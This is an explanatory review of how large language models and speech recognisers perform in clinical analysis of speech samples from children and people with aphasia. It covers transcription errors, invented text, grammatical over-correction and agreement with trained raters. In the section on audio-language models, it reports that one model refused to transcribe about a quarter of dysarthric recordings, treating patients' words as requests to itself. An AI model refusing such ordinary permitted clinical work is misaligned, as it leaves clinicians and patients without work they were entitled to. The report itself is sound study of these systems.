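# Large language models in the clinical analysis of speech samples: validity, clinician overreliance and human oversight

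## What is a speech sample, and how do clinicians analyse it?

A speech sample is a recording of someone talking, telling a story or describing a picture, which a clinician collects to assess the speaker's language. The clinician is usually a speech-language pathologist (called a speech and language therapist in Britain and Ireland), who assesses and treats speech, language and communication disorders. Clinicians typically use a child's sample to help determine whether the child has a language disorder, and often use an adult's to check for aphasia, the loss or impairment of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke. Researchers also study speech for signs of dementia and mental illness. Transcribing a sample and measuring its vocabulary, grammar and content is called language sample analysis, though aphasia specialists more often call it discourse analysis.

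Analysing a speech sample by hand takes so long that many clinicians skip it. Large language models, AI systems that are trained on vast amounts of text and respond to instructions in ordinary language, can now do parts of the analysis in seconds. How far to trust them depends on the part, since some parts only involve counting and others need a trained ear.

### Why clinicians record natural speech

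A standardised test gives everyone the same items and scores their answers relative to other people of the same age. This makes comparison easy, but the items are narrow. *Let's Chat About Spoken Discourse* (Dutta, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that structured aphasia tests mostly cover isolated words and sentences, whereas people with aphasia have trouble telling stories and holding conversations. Test norms also typically leave out people who communicate through speech-generating devices, according to *Language Sample Collection and Analysis* (Mooney, Bean and Sonntag, 2021). Researchers have recommended speech samples to reduce bias against children who speak a non-mainstream dialect or are learning several languages.

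A test and a speech sample can also give different results for the same child. *Using Computer Programs for Language Sample Analysis* (Pezold, Imgrund and Storkel, 2020) describes Julia, a girl aged four years and nine months, who scored 98 for expressive language on a standardised preschool test where 100 is average. But her mother reported that she had difficulty with expressive language, and Julia was already seeing a speech-language pathologist. In a recording of her at play, her utterances averaged 3.92 morphemes (the smallest meaningful units of language, so that "cats" has two), just below the range of 3.96 to 5.54 for most typical children her age. Such a small shortfall proves little, but it fits the mother's account better than the test score does.

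### From recording to interpretation

The task a clinician uses to get a person talking affects the speech they produce. Pezold and colleagues repeat the usual advice to use toy play with children under about four or five, conversation or stories with older children, and, from about eight to ten, an explanation of how to play a game or sport. For adults with aphasia, clinicians commonly use a picture. Because the picture fixes the content, the clinician knows what the speaker was trying to say, but the task can produce a list of names instead of connected speech and can miss mild impairments. Conversation is closer to daily life but harder to compare between people.

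The clinician then records and transcribes the speech. *Presence, Completeness, and Accuracy of Main Concepts in the Connected Speech* (Nicholas and Brookshire, 1995) describes a careful procedure. The researchers asked each speaker for about a minute of talk per picture or question, prompted once if the speaker stopped before 15 seconds, and taped everything. One speech-language pathologist transcribed the tape, a second checked the transcript, and Nicholas settled the disagreements. A good transcript keeps the false starts, wrong words and missing endings because they are the evidence. Speech recognition software can mishear or correct them. Fifty utterances are usually enough to measure average utterance length and range of vocabulary. Detailed grammatical analysis may need 100, and even samples of that size gave four-year-olds too few chances to use particular word endings.

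Next the transcriber divides the talk into utterances. One common rule counts each main clause, together with any clauses that depend on it, as one utterance. The choice of rule affects averages such as words per utterance, because "he ran and he fell" could be one utterance of five words or two utterances of two and three. Someone then codes the transcript, marking fillers, repetitions, abandoned utterances and errors so that later counts include or exclude them consistently.

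Suppose a child says during play, "Doggie running. He want cookies. I see it." A common measure of children's grammar is mean length of utterance, calculated here as the average number of morphemes per utterance. The first utterance has three morphemes (doggie, run, -ing), with "doggie" counted as one by convention. The second has four (he, want, cookie, -s) and the third has three, so the mean is 3.33. An adult would have said "he wants", and the missing -s may be a clinical sign, since children with language disorders have particular trouble with such endings. But very young children routinely drop the -s, some dialects of English omit it, and this is only one instance. Including the -s would raise the mean only to 3.67, and also including the "is" missing from "Doggie running" would raise it to 4.00. A clinician who saw only the 3.33 could not tell what was missing, so someone has to notice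 the omissions and code them.

The clinician can then compare the figures with those of other children, and the choice of comparison group can matter more than the counting. Pezold and colleagues used three tools to analyse 50-utterance samples from Julia and Sam, a boy of the same age. CLAN and SALT are computer programs for analysing transcripts, and SUGAR is a procedure for a simpler analysis in a word processor. Each has its own set of comparison samples.

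| | CLAN | SALT | SUGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison samples near the child's age | 141 | 25 | 55 |
| Sam: mean length of utterance | 3.08 | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| Sam: standard deviations from the group mean | −1.13 | −1.93 | −2.41 |
| Julia: mean length of utterance | 3.90 | 3.92 | 4.06 |
| Julia: standard deviations from the group mean | −0.39 | −1.08 | −1.61 |

The raw values barely differ, yet Julia looks ordinary compared with CLAN's children and well behind compared with SUGAR's. Part of the gap arises because SUGAR's comparison children were in a structured conversation while Julia and Sam were playing, and because SALT's age band was wider. None of the three databases meets the usual standard for norms, which is at least 100 children per age group and a sample representative of the population. The position is no better for aphasia, where respondents to an international survey, *Current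 Practices in Spoken Discourse Assessment and Analysis*, reported a lack of normative data altogether.

Clinicians therefore weigh the numbers alongside history, other tests and what the family reports. Sam's case is the easier one because his utterances were short by all three comparisons, his expressive score on the standardised test was 83, and his mother was worried about kindergarten. When Pezold and colleagues went back over the transcript by hand, they noticed something an average would not have shown, which was that he left "do" out of questions, as in "What this one look like?" They suggested such questions as a possible goal for therapy.

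### Measuring how much a speaker gets across

In aphasia, the main concern is often how much a person conveys rather than their grammar, because someone may speak in fragments and still be understood, or speak fluently and convey very little. Clinicians therefore count correct information units, which are words that are intelligible, accurate, relevant and informative about the picture or topic. Nicholas and Brookshire introduced the idea in a 1993 paper, and *Spoken Discourse Analysis Resources for Clinicians* (2025), an appendix to the tutorial on discourse in aphasia, sets out the counting rules.

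One standard drawing, Cat Rescue, shows a cat stuck in a tree, a man climbing up to it, a dog barking below and a fire truck arriving. Suppose someone describes it like this: "He's climbing up. Um, the cat is, is in the tree. It's hard to see that. And the dog is barking." The description has 22 words, since "um" does not count and each contraction counts as two. Nine of them are not correct information units. "He" does not qualify because the speaker has not yet said who "he" is. The second "is" is a repetition, the rules exclude "and", and the six words of "It's hard to see that" are a comment on the task. That leaves 13 of 22, or 59 per cent. If the description took 20 seconds, the speaker produced 39 correct information units a minute, a measure of efficiency.

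Only part of this scoring is mechanical. Anyone looking at the drawing knows who "he" is, so a rater could easily credit the word even though the rule excludes it. The rater's experience also affects the score. *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues, 2026) suggests that raters who know aphasic speech may recover the meaning of a distorted word that others would mark unintelligible, and the person scoring is often the treating clinician, who knows how the patient talks.

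Counts of informative words also do not capture how much of the gist a speaker conveys, as Nicholas and Brookshire, who devised the measure, acknowledged in 1995. The invented description above, for example, scores 59 per cent without mentioning the man or the rescue. Nicholas and Brookshire proposed adding a second score for the main concepts.

### How long it takes, and who does it

Scott, Gillon and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolution of an Innovative Online Task to Monitor Children's Oral Narrative*, repeat an older rule of thumb that each minute of a typically developing child's speech takes five minutes to transcribe. Pezold and colleagues took less time, transcribing Sam's eight-minute segment in 22 minutes by repeating everything aloud to Google's voice typing and checking the result. Coding then took 2 to 4 minutes for SUGAR, 5 to 11 for CLAN and 5 to 15 for SALT. Transcription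 and coding together therefore take about half an hour per child, before any interpretation. Scoring correct information units takes more work. Pittman and colleagues report that, in an earlier project, two trained raters needed about five months to score and cross-check roughly 560 samples, including scoring a fifth of them a second time.

Estimates of how many clinicians use language sample analysis depend a good deal on what counts as using it. *Use Of Language Sample Analysis By School-Based Slps* (Pavelko, Owens and colleagues, 2016) found that a third of American school clinicians had not used the method at all in 2012–2013. Most of the rest analysed fewer than ten samples that year and transcribed while the child was talking. Little had changed by the time of *Updates on Clinical Language Sampling Practices* (Wilder and Redmond, 2024), a survey of 337 American clinicians. It found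 that 60 per cent had used the method in the past year, but 62 per cent reported using their own protocol, which makes comparison with any norm doubtful. Of those who had not used it, 74 per cent cited lack of time. *A Look into the Perspectives of the School-Based Speech Language Pathologist* (McDermet, 2026), a smaller survey of 107 school clinicians, found that 47 per cent had skipped the analysis because of their workload.

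Clinicians who treat aphasia report much the same. In *UK speech and language therapists' views and reported practices of discourse analysis* (Cruice, Botting and colleagues, 2020), 211 British therapists answered a survey. Of these, 30 per cent said they often collected such samples, and they seldom recorded them. Therapists who are keen on speech samples are probably more likely to answer a survey about them, so the true figures may be lower.

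Training alone does not seem to get clinicians to analyse speech samples more often. In *Language Sample Analysis in Clinical Practice*, Klatte, van Heugten and colleagues (2022) trained clinicians to use CLAN and found that they analysed samples no more often than before, because they still lacked time.

### What the older programs automate

CLAN is free, unlike SALT, but the bigger difference is how morphemes are identified. In SALT, a person marks them in the transcript, writing "it/'s" to show that "it's" has two, and the program does the counting and compares the results with those of other speakers. CLAN identifies morphemes automatically. Its MOR component labels each word's part of speech and endings, with about 94 per cent accuracy on average, and its GRASP component identifies the grammatical relations between words. In their manual introducing clinicians to CLAN, Bernstein Ratner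 and Brundage (2023) add that the program links the transcript to the recording, and they claim it can make accurate transcription up to five times as fast.

Venturini, Hennhöfer and colleagues (2026), in *TalkTag*, stress that MOR and GRASP recover the structure of what the speaker said but do not identify errors in it. To code "Yesterday I walk to school" as missing a past-tense ending, someone has to work out that the child meant "walked", because the ending is not in the transcript. Correct information units also require human judgement. TalkBank, the project that maintains CLAN, provides instructions in *Correct Information Units (CIUs)* for a person to mark every word that should not count, after which the program counts the others. Software has long done the arithmetic, but people still make the judgements it depends on, and these take most of the time.

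### What a language model does differently

*An AI Tutorial for Speech and Language Therapists* (Oliveira-Buckley, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts programs that follow rules with systems that learn patterns from data. A large language model is the second kind. It produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, and its developers have trained it further to follow instructions. A clinician can paste in a transcript, add the definition of a correct information unit and ask the model to label every word, without having to write a rule for each case. The instruction may include a few worked examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting).

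This flexibility has drawbacks that a rule-following program avoids. CLAN gives the same output for the same transcript every time, whereas a language model usually picks among likely continuations with some randomness, so two runs can differ. Pittman and colleagues removed the randomness by making each model always choose its most likely next word, which makes the output repeatable but no more correct. A model also may not follow its instructions exactly. The three models that worked acceptably in their tests (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all small models from 2024) wrote out some reasoning before the list of labels, although the prompt told them to return only the list. And when a language model outputs a total, it predicts the number as it does any other text, unless it passes the counting to a separate program, as current systems can.

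People use large language models for three different tasks, and evidence about one does not apply to the others. The first is counting and labelling, which produces the mean length of utterance, error codes or correct information units. Researchers can check this output word by word against a trained rater's. The second is classifying the sample, for example as "aphasia" or "no aphasia". The appropriate comparison is with a diagnosis that clinicians reached by other means, but a model may classify correctly for reasons that have little to do with language. The third is drafting an interpretation of what the findings mean for the patient and what therapy might aim at. There is no reference answer for this, so experts have to read and judge the draft, which can be fluent and still omit the most important point.

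### Agreement and validity

Studies of labelling and classifying report standard figures, including precision, recall and the F1 score. Suppose a transcript has 100 words and a trained rater marks 60 of them as correct information units. A model marks 70, and 56 of those are among the rater's 60. Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that are right, here 56 of 70, or 0.80. Recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds, here 56 of 60, or 0.93. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.86 in this example.

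Cohen's kappa makes an allowance for luck. Rater and model agree on 82 words, the 56 that both marked and 26 that neither did. But two raters who marked 60 and 70 per cent of the words at random would already agree on 54 of them. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the model has covered:

kappa = (0.82 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.61

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters a great deal when most words belong to one category. In the sixteen transcripts that Pittman and colleagues used, 1,191 of 1,893 words were correct information units. A program that labelled every word as informative would score an F1 of 0.77 but a kappa of 0.

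Some studies report a correlation between totals, which is even weaker evidence of agreement because two raters can reach the same count for each transcript while marking different words. Human raters also disagree with each other. When Nicholas and Brookshire had two people score main concepts independently, the two raters agreed on 86 per cent of decisions on average for speakers with aphasia, but on only 74 per cent for the most impaired speaker.

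Validity is the degree to which evidence supports using a score for a stated clinical purpose, so a score may be valid for tracking a patient's progress but not for diagnosis. It requires agreement with trained raters, because what clinicians know about measures such as mean length of utterance or correct information units comes from scores that people produced by following the rules. If a model's scores differ, that knowledge does not carry over to them. A model that disagreed with the raters could in principle score the samples better, but it would then be producing a new measure, and someone would have to collect the evidence for it from scratch.

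Agreement between raters does not establish validity, because the score they agree on may be a poor guide to the clinical question. For example, the type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and a computer can match a careful human's result exactly. Yet Pezold and colleagues cite research in which the ratio failed to distinguish children with language disorders from children without them. They also warn against diagnosing from mean length of utterance alone, and against using it to identify impairment after the age of seven. In aphasia, Cruice and colleagues describe a 2017 review of 58 measures of the information in speech. The count of correct information units was among the most reliable, but the reviewers still concluded that such measures were not good enough to be the sole basis for a diagnosis or for judging whether treatment had worked.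 That limit would still apply to a model that matched trained raters on every word.

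## What is lost when speech is turned into text?

The measures described so far start from a transcript. Automatic speech recognition, software that turns recorded speech into text, can produce one far faster than a person can type it. Most users of this software want a readable version of what someone meant, but a clinician needs exactly what the person said, including the mistakes.

### Why speech recognition corrects grammar

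Most of the research on this problem concerns Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *KIDSPEAK*, describe how it works. The program handles sound in 30-second stretches and converts each into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. A component called the encoder turns the spectrogram into a series of numerical summaries, each covering 20 milliseconds. Another component, the decoder, then produces the text one piece at a time. At each step it estimates

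P(next piece of text | the sound, the text so far)

and normally outputs the most probable piece. The result therefore depends partly on the sound and partly on which words usually follow the ones already there.

The child in the earlier example said "He want cookies." A final -s is short and quiet, so the recording may not make clear whether there was one. Suppose the sound alone makes "want" twice as likely as "wants", but "wants" is twenty times as common after "he" in the text that the recogniser learned from. Combining the two gives odds of ten to one for "wants", which the child did not say. (Whisper does not calculate the two separately, but its training has much the same effect.) With a very clear recording, the sound might make "want" a hundred times as likely as "wants", and the transcript would then keep the child's error.

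If the recogniser adds the -s, the mean length of utterance for the child's three utterances rises from 3.33 to 3.67, and the possible clinical sign disappears. Nobody reading the transcript could tell that the ending had been added. Small changes like this can matter even in a full-length sample. Two added endings in the 50 utterances from Julia, the four-year-old in the previous section, would have moved her from just below the typical range into it.

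There is direct evidence that recognisers tidy up what people say. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) examined 200 utterances from family recordings where Whisper's output differed from a person's transcript, even though a separate program had predicted it would be accurate. In 84 of them, Whisper's version was more grammatical or more complete, as when the fragment "what I'm thinking" became "that's what I'm thinking". *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026), a study of Dutch children, found the same thing with single words. One recording stopped partway through "blazen" (to blow), but the recogniser gave the whole word. In another, the child mispronounced "braden" (to roast), but the transcript showed it as correct.

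A clinician would want to know how often a recogniser restores the word endings that children with language disorders leave out, but neither study measured this. Fürst, Steindl and Schäfer (2026) suggest in *Multimodal LLMs are not all you need for Pediatric Speech Language Pathology* that language models over-correct disordered speech into proper words and sentences, but they call this an intuition and did not test it.

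A transcript can look like ordinary English even when the recogniser gets the words badly wrong. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a four-year-old non-native speaker said "because he cracked his egg", and Whisper transcribed it as "because do you grab this egg?" An older recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, produced "because fee practis ed", which is no more accurate but is obviously wrong.

### What a plain transcript leaves out

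A transcript can have every word right and still omit most of what a clinician listens for.

| What the speaker does | What a plain transcript usually shows | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses for a long time, or gets stuck before a word | Nothing | Aphasia, stuttering |
| Repeats sounds, starts again, says "um" | Often one clean phrase | Stuttering, aphasia |
| Says "dow" for "cow", or lisps | "Cow", or some other real word | Speech sound disorders |
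| Speaks with flat or unusual intonation | Nothing | Aphasia, dysarthria |
| Sounds strained, slurred or hoarse | The words alone | Dysarthria, voice disorders |

Stuttering is the clearest example of what a transcript can lose. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) lists five types: blocks, prolonged sounds, repeated sounds, repeated words or phrases, and interjections. Ordinary spelling can show the repetitions and interjections, but not a silent block. *An End-to-End Approach to Automatic Speech Assessment for Cantonese-speaking People with Aphasia* (2019) notes that patients with aphasia can have different combinations of trouble finding words, a lack of fluency, a voice disorder and abnormal intonation. Trouble finding words may leave traces in a transcript, but a voice disorder will not.

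Some of these losses come from how companies set up their products. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial services using transcripts from October 2023. Most removed fillers such as "um" by default, and most removed word fragments, while Amazon's kept both. Whisper sometimes also deleted repeated words. One speaker with aphasia began a sentence "H- h- he he wanted to", which became "He wanted to" in the fully cleaned version.

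People with aphasia may well want a cleaned-up transcript. When Mei and colleagues showed six of them different versions, all six preferred the cleanest because it was closest to what they had meant to say. That version makes sense for sending a message, but it removes evidence that clinicians need for assessment. Some of the people interviewed could see the use of a fuller transcript for tracking their progress in therapy.

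Automatic transcription can at least preserve fillers. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) tested CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed for verbatim transcription, on thirteen speakers and found that it transcribed 93 per cent of their filled pauses correctly. But a clinical transcript also needs annotation, and a verbatim recogniser does not mark words the speaker left out. In *Heritage language development in Spanish–English-speaking preschoolers*, for example, the transcribers put false starts in brackets and marked each omitted word with an asterisk.

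### Error rates on disordered speech

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words in the correct transcript

A rate of 0 means there are no errors, and added words can push the rate above 1. The measure gives every error the same weight. The child's three utterances contain eight words, so changing "want" to "wants" gives a rate of 1/8, or 0.125. Changing "I see it" to "I see that" also gives 0.125, but it does not change the mean length of utterance or the clinical picture.

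Mei and colleagues' figures for aphasia cover 321 speakers with the condition and 216 without. The best service had a word error rate of 0.12 for speakers with aphasia and 0.06 for the others, and the worst had 0.17 and 0.09. Averaged across the six services, the rate was 0.12 for anomic aphasia, a mild form in which people mainly have trouble finding words, 0.22 for Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting, and 0.31 for global aphasia, the most severe form (though only 12 speakers had it). Recognition was therefore worst for the people whose speech most needs careful analysis. The researchers also removed fillers, fragments and repetitions from both transcripts before comparing them, so the error rates don't include mistakes in these features, which a clinician would want to know about.

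Fürst and colleagues report newer results for children, based on 926 recordings of 262 children with and without speech sound disorders. They fine-tuned several versions of Whisper, training them further on transcripts by a speech pathologist. On recordings with ordinary transcripts, the best version (large-v3-turbo) reached a word error rate of 0.194 and matched the pathologist's text exactly 64 per cent of the time. That is good for this kind of speech, but about one word in five is still a lot to correct.

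Fürst and colleagues also compared Whisper with multimodal models, language models that accept audio or images directly. They used the full set of recordings, for which some reference texts describe vowels ("close-front-round-vowel") instead of giving words. The best fine-tuned Whisper had an error rate of 0.293, and the best fine-tuned multimodal model, Qwen2-Audio-7B, had 0.572. Another, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, had 1.762, which means it made more errors than there were words. The type of model may not fully explain this gap, since Fürst and colleagues added noise and changes of pitch to Whisper's training recordings and took the multimodal results from earlier work, and all of the multimodal models were small.

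How accurate a transcript needs to be depends on its purpose. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a recogniser that researchers adapted to one Czech man's speech. When he read from a script, more than a third of the characters were still wrong, even after the researchers had merged letters that sound alike. Yet he was pleased with it and said that it understood him most of the time. A transcript with that many errors can help someone communicate but be useless for measuring their language.

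### Invented text

Recognisers also sometimes produce words that nobody said, which researchers call hallucination. In the best-known study, *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings of speakers with aphasia and a comparison group through Whisper in April and May 2023. They found invented text in 1.4 per cent of the transcripts. The rate was 1.7 per cent for speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent for the others. Whisper correctly transcribed one speaker's account of calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Other transcripts ended with thanks for watching, probably because Whisper's training data included online videos.

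Additions like these make a speaker look more impaired, whereas corrected grammar has the opposite effect. If the recogniser added "Thank you for watching!" to the previous section's description of the Cat Rescue drawing, the share of correct information units would fall from 59 to 50 per cent.

Pauses seem to contribute to invented text. Recordings of speakers with aphasia had no detectable voice for an average of 41 per cent of their length, against 15 per cent for the comparison group, and recordings with a larger share of silence tended to have more invented text. This fits how the decoder works, because during a silence the audio provides little guidance, but the preceding text still makes some continuations more likely than others. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, similarly describe invented text as one possible result when the audio no longer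 adequately guides the transcript.

Whisper soon improved. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings for which it had produced invented text, and only 12 still had the problem. They found no invented text when they ran the same recordings through five competing companies' services, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The test favoured the competitors, because the researchers had chosen the recordings on which Whisper failed. But Mei and colleagues later checked a broader set and also found invented text only in Whisper's output. Of the 56 cases they confirmed, 53 came from speakers with aphasia, who had supplied about 70 per cent of the recordings.

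The conclusion no longer holds for newer systems. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four recognisers built on language models with files that contained only noise, and they produced text for 25 to 36 per cent of the files. The paper's method reduced this to 4.5 per cent. In *HALAS* (2026), people checked the output of several modern recognisers and found invented text in 21 to 44 per cent of utterances, depending on the system. Whisper also still produces invented text. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that the large-v3 version produced text for 87 per cent of recordings without speech, and reduced this to 27 per cent by adjusting the model's internal processing.

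These rates are much higher than the 1.4 per cent from 2023, mainly because the newer studies used noise and other difficult audio to study invented text, whereas Koenecke and colleagues used ordinary interviews. The newer studies show that the problem persists and that developers can reduce it, but they do not give a current rate for people with aphasia.

Health services also use speech recognition to write up consultations. The University of Cincinnati's *Is speech-to-text AI really reliable?* (2026) describes the risks, including worse performance on disordered speech and too little human review. It is based on Elsayed's *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026), which synthesises earlier literature and contains no new measurements. Elsayed proposes that clinicians should at least check the medications, problems, plan and important negatives before signing a note.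 That is sensible for a medical note, where a missing -s does no harm, but in a speech sample someone would have to check every word against the recording.

### Can a model work from the sound instead?

A multimodal model might avoid some of these losses, because it does not need a transcript first. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes the usual design. An encoder, often Whisper's, extracts features from the sound, a connector compresses them into a form the language model can process, and the language model generates the answer. A lisp or a long pause can therefore influence the answer without being transcribed. But the language model still generates likely text, so it can correct the speaker's errors or add words the speaker did not say.

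*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) measured how often several models' transcripts of dysarthric speech contained more errors than there were words to transcribe. For Voxtral-Small, this happened in 2.6 per cent of outputs with no background information and 8.3 per cent when the prompt included a clinical description of the speaker. Some models produced loops of the disfluencies mentioned in the description. A clinician who tells a model that a patient repeats sounds might thus get a transcript containing repetitions that never happened. When given the description, Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about a quarter of the recordings, often because it treated the speaker's words as a request to itself.

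Stanford AI Lab tested 15 models, including some from the GPT-4 and Gemini families, on children's speech and found that good transcription was neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate diagnosis. Some models that transcribed only moderately well were among the better classifiers, though none reached a clinical standard. The researchers think these models probably used intonation and articulation, which text omits. That is plausible, but the result alone cannot rule out that the models relied on something irrelevant in the recordings.

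Good transcription is not sufficient. If a child with a speech disorder says "ca" and the recogniser outputs "cat", the text shows the intended word but no trace of the disorder. Software can also find useful evidence without recognising any words. *Computer-assisted syllable analysis of continuous speech* (Speights, MacAuslan and Boyce, 2024) used a program that detects syllable-like patterns in sound to analyse speech from 60 preschoolers. The 16 with speech disorders produced fewer well-formed patterns than the others.

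The Stanford result, however, concerns speech sound disorders, where the evidence is in the sound itself. It does not apply to measures of grammar and content, which still require an accurate transcript. If a recogniser turns "he want" into "he wants", the count of grammatical errors will be wrong, even if a model working from the same recording classifies the child correctly.

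## Does a language model score a transcript as a trained clinician would?

Even with a perfect transcript, someone has to apply the scoring rules. Several research groups have had language models do this and compared the results with trained raters' scores. The models do well at noticing whether the speaker mentioned something, but badly at judging how informative each word is or how a whole conversation went.

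### Correct information units

Pittman and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a clinical measure, using sixteen descriptions of the Cat Rescue drawing. Some of the speakers had no aphasia, and the others had mild, moderate or severe aphasia. Two trained raters labelled all 1,893 words and settled their disagreements. The researchers then tested four small open models on the same task. Three were the 2024 models mentioned earlier. The fourth, Phi-3-mini, was smaller and proved too unreliable to use.

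Each prompt explained what counts as a correct information unit and described the drawing, since whether a word is accurate depends on what the picture shows. The models received the transcripts in pieces of about 16 words. This probably made the task harder, because the rules often depend on what came before, such as whether the speaker has already said who "he" is. For few-shot prompting, the researchers added labelled examples from five of the transcripts and tested the models on the other eleven. They repeated the test with five different splits of the transcripts.

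Without examples, the three usable models found only 25 to 51 per cent of the informative words. (The paper describes this zero-shot prompt inconsistently, and the prompt may have contained one example.) With examples, they found far more, and the best F1 score, Llama's, rose from 0.620 to 0.817. Results did not differ significantly between fixed examples and examples chosen afresh for each piece of transcript. Even with examples, kappa was only 0.19 to 0.27. Pittman and colleagues call this fair to moderate agreement, although on the usual scale moderate starts at 0.41.

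The same labels have an F1 of 0.817, which looks good, and a kappa of 0.19, which looks poor. The calculation below uses averages from the paper to explain the difference, but it is approximate and is not Pittman and colleagues' own.

With fixed examples, Llama had an accuracy of 0.711, a precision of 0.714 and a recall of 0.955. Let p be the share of test words that the raters considered informative. Llama found 0.955p of these and missed 0.045p. Only 71.4 per cent of the words it marked were right, so it must have marked 0.955p / 0.714 = 1.338p in total, including 0.383p by mistake. Its errors therefore come to 0.428p. An accuracy of 0.711 means that 0.289 of all its labels were errors, so

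p = 0.289 / 0.428 ≈ 0.68

The raters thus counted about 68 of every 100 test words as informative, and Llama counted about 90. The clinical score is the share of informative words, so Llama inflated it by about a third. It rejected only about a fifth of the 32 words that the raters rejected. Calling every word informative would have given an F1 of 0.81, almost the same as Llama's.

The same calculation for the other models gives these figures:

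| | Words counted as informative, per 100 | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained raters | 65–68 | – | – |
| Llama, no examples | 44 | 0.620 | 0.196 |
| Llama, fixed examples | 90 | 0.817 | 0.189 |
| Mistral, no examples | 38 | 0.549 | 0.134 |
| Mistral, fixed examples | 80 | 0.776 | 0.220 |
| Qwen, no examples | 19 | 0.385 | 0.125 |
| Qwen, fixed examples | 75 | 0.782 | 0.270 |
| Counting every word | 100 | 0.81 | 0 |

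The examples moved Llama from counting far too few words to counting far too many, and its kappa hardly changed, but Qwen and Mistral improved. Qwen had the highest kappa and inflated patients' scores the least. A clinic that picked the model with the best F1 would get the one that inflated them the most.

The models did best on speakers with mild aphasia, with F1 between 0.77 and 0.90. They did worst on speakers with moderate aphasia, where they counted far too many words as informative. (The severe group produced only 11 words, too few to analyse.) Part of this drop is arithmetical, because a scorer that accepts nearly every word gets a lower F1 when fewer of the words are informative. If only half of a speaker's words were informative, accepting all of them would give an F1 of 0.67. Still, the models did overcount informative words, and the overcount is likely to be largest for speakers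 who convey the least information.

Llama agreed with the consensus labels 71 per cent of the time, but it is harder to say how far this falls short of human agreement. The two raters' totals for each transcript had a correlation of 0.985. However, someone who talks for longer usually produces more informative words, so even a program that counted every word as informative would probably correlate well with the raters. Pittman and colleagues cite a better benchmark, a 2024 study of Mandarin speakers by Deng and colleagues. Its raters agreed point by point 90 per cent of the time for people with mild aphasia and 92 per cent for people without it.

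A conventional program can do better if it has enough scored transcripts to learn from. Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Machine Learning for Aphasic Discourse Analysis*, used 130 descriptions of the same drawing to train and test five such programs. The best one finds the cases in its training data most similar to a word and gives the word their most common label. Its accuracy was 0.824, which implies a kappa of about 0.47 and almost no inflation. The two studies used different sets of words, so the comparison is loose. The 2025 paper also shows how fine the judgements are. In "uh bog uh dog chased a xxx up a tree", where "xxx" marks unintelligible speech, the raters accepted "dog" but not "bog". They accepted the second "a" but not the first, presumably because no recognisable noun follows the first.

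### What happened in the story

Checking whether a speaker mentioned a particular detail is easier. *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks* (Kleiman, 2026) tested five 2024-generation models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The models scored 25 people's descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture, a drawing often used to check for cognitive impairment, against a list of 22 details. They were about as accurate as people when measured against the consensus of three human raters.

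Nicholas and Brookshire's main concepts are a more demanding version of the same idea. The scorer decides whether each essential point of a story is present and, if so, whether it is accurate and complete. *Large Language Models’ Ability to Assess Main Concepts in Story Retelling* (2025) compared GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B with human raters on 1,760 retellings of eight short stories. People with aphasia watched or listened to the stories and discussed them with a conversation partner, who then retold what the two had worked out together. All three models' scores correlated strongly with the raters'.

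That is encouraging, but correlation cannot detect the kind of error Llama made. If a model scored every retelling a third higher than the raters did, the correlation would still be perfect. The researchers also used a method that separates real differences between retellings from differences between scorers, which also indicated reliable scoring. However, some of the retellings came from the conversation partners, whose speech is presumably easier to score than that of people with aphasia.

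Kleiman, Rader and colleagues (2025) reported a weaker result in a smaller study, *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o corrected transcripts of 28 people recalling a story, half of whom had mild cognitive impairment. The model used the same criteria as the human raters, but its scores correlated with theirs at only about 0.65, which means the two sets of scores shared less than half their variance.

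In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four models look for 17 story elements in 64 narratives by children, young adults and older adults. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, agreed with the two human raters at an average kappa of 0.794, compared with 0.872 between the raters themselves. Zhao and colleagues describe the speakers only by age, so the result may not carry over to disordered speech.

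In one of the stories, a dog notices sausages in a boy's bag and steals them. A narrator who says that the dog "wanted to eat" them has given its goal, "was grabbing" describes an attempt, and "ate" gives the outcome. People sometimes disagree about attempts as well, but the models had more difficulty:

| Story element | Kappa between the two people | DeepSeek-R1 with people | Average of four models with people |
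|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Outcome | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Goal | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Event that starts the action | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Attempt | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
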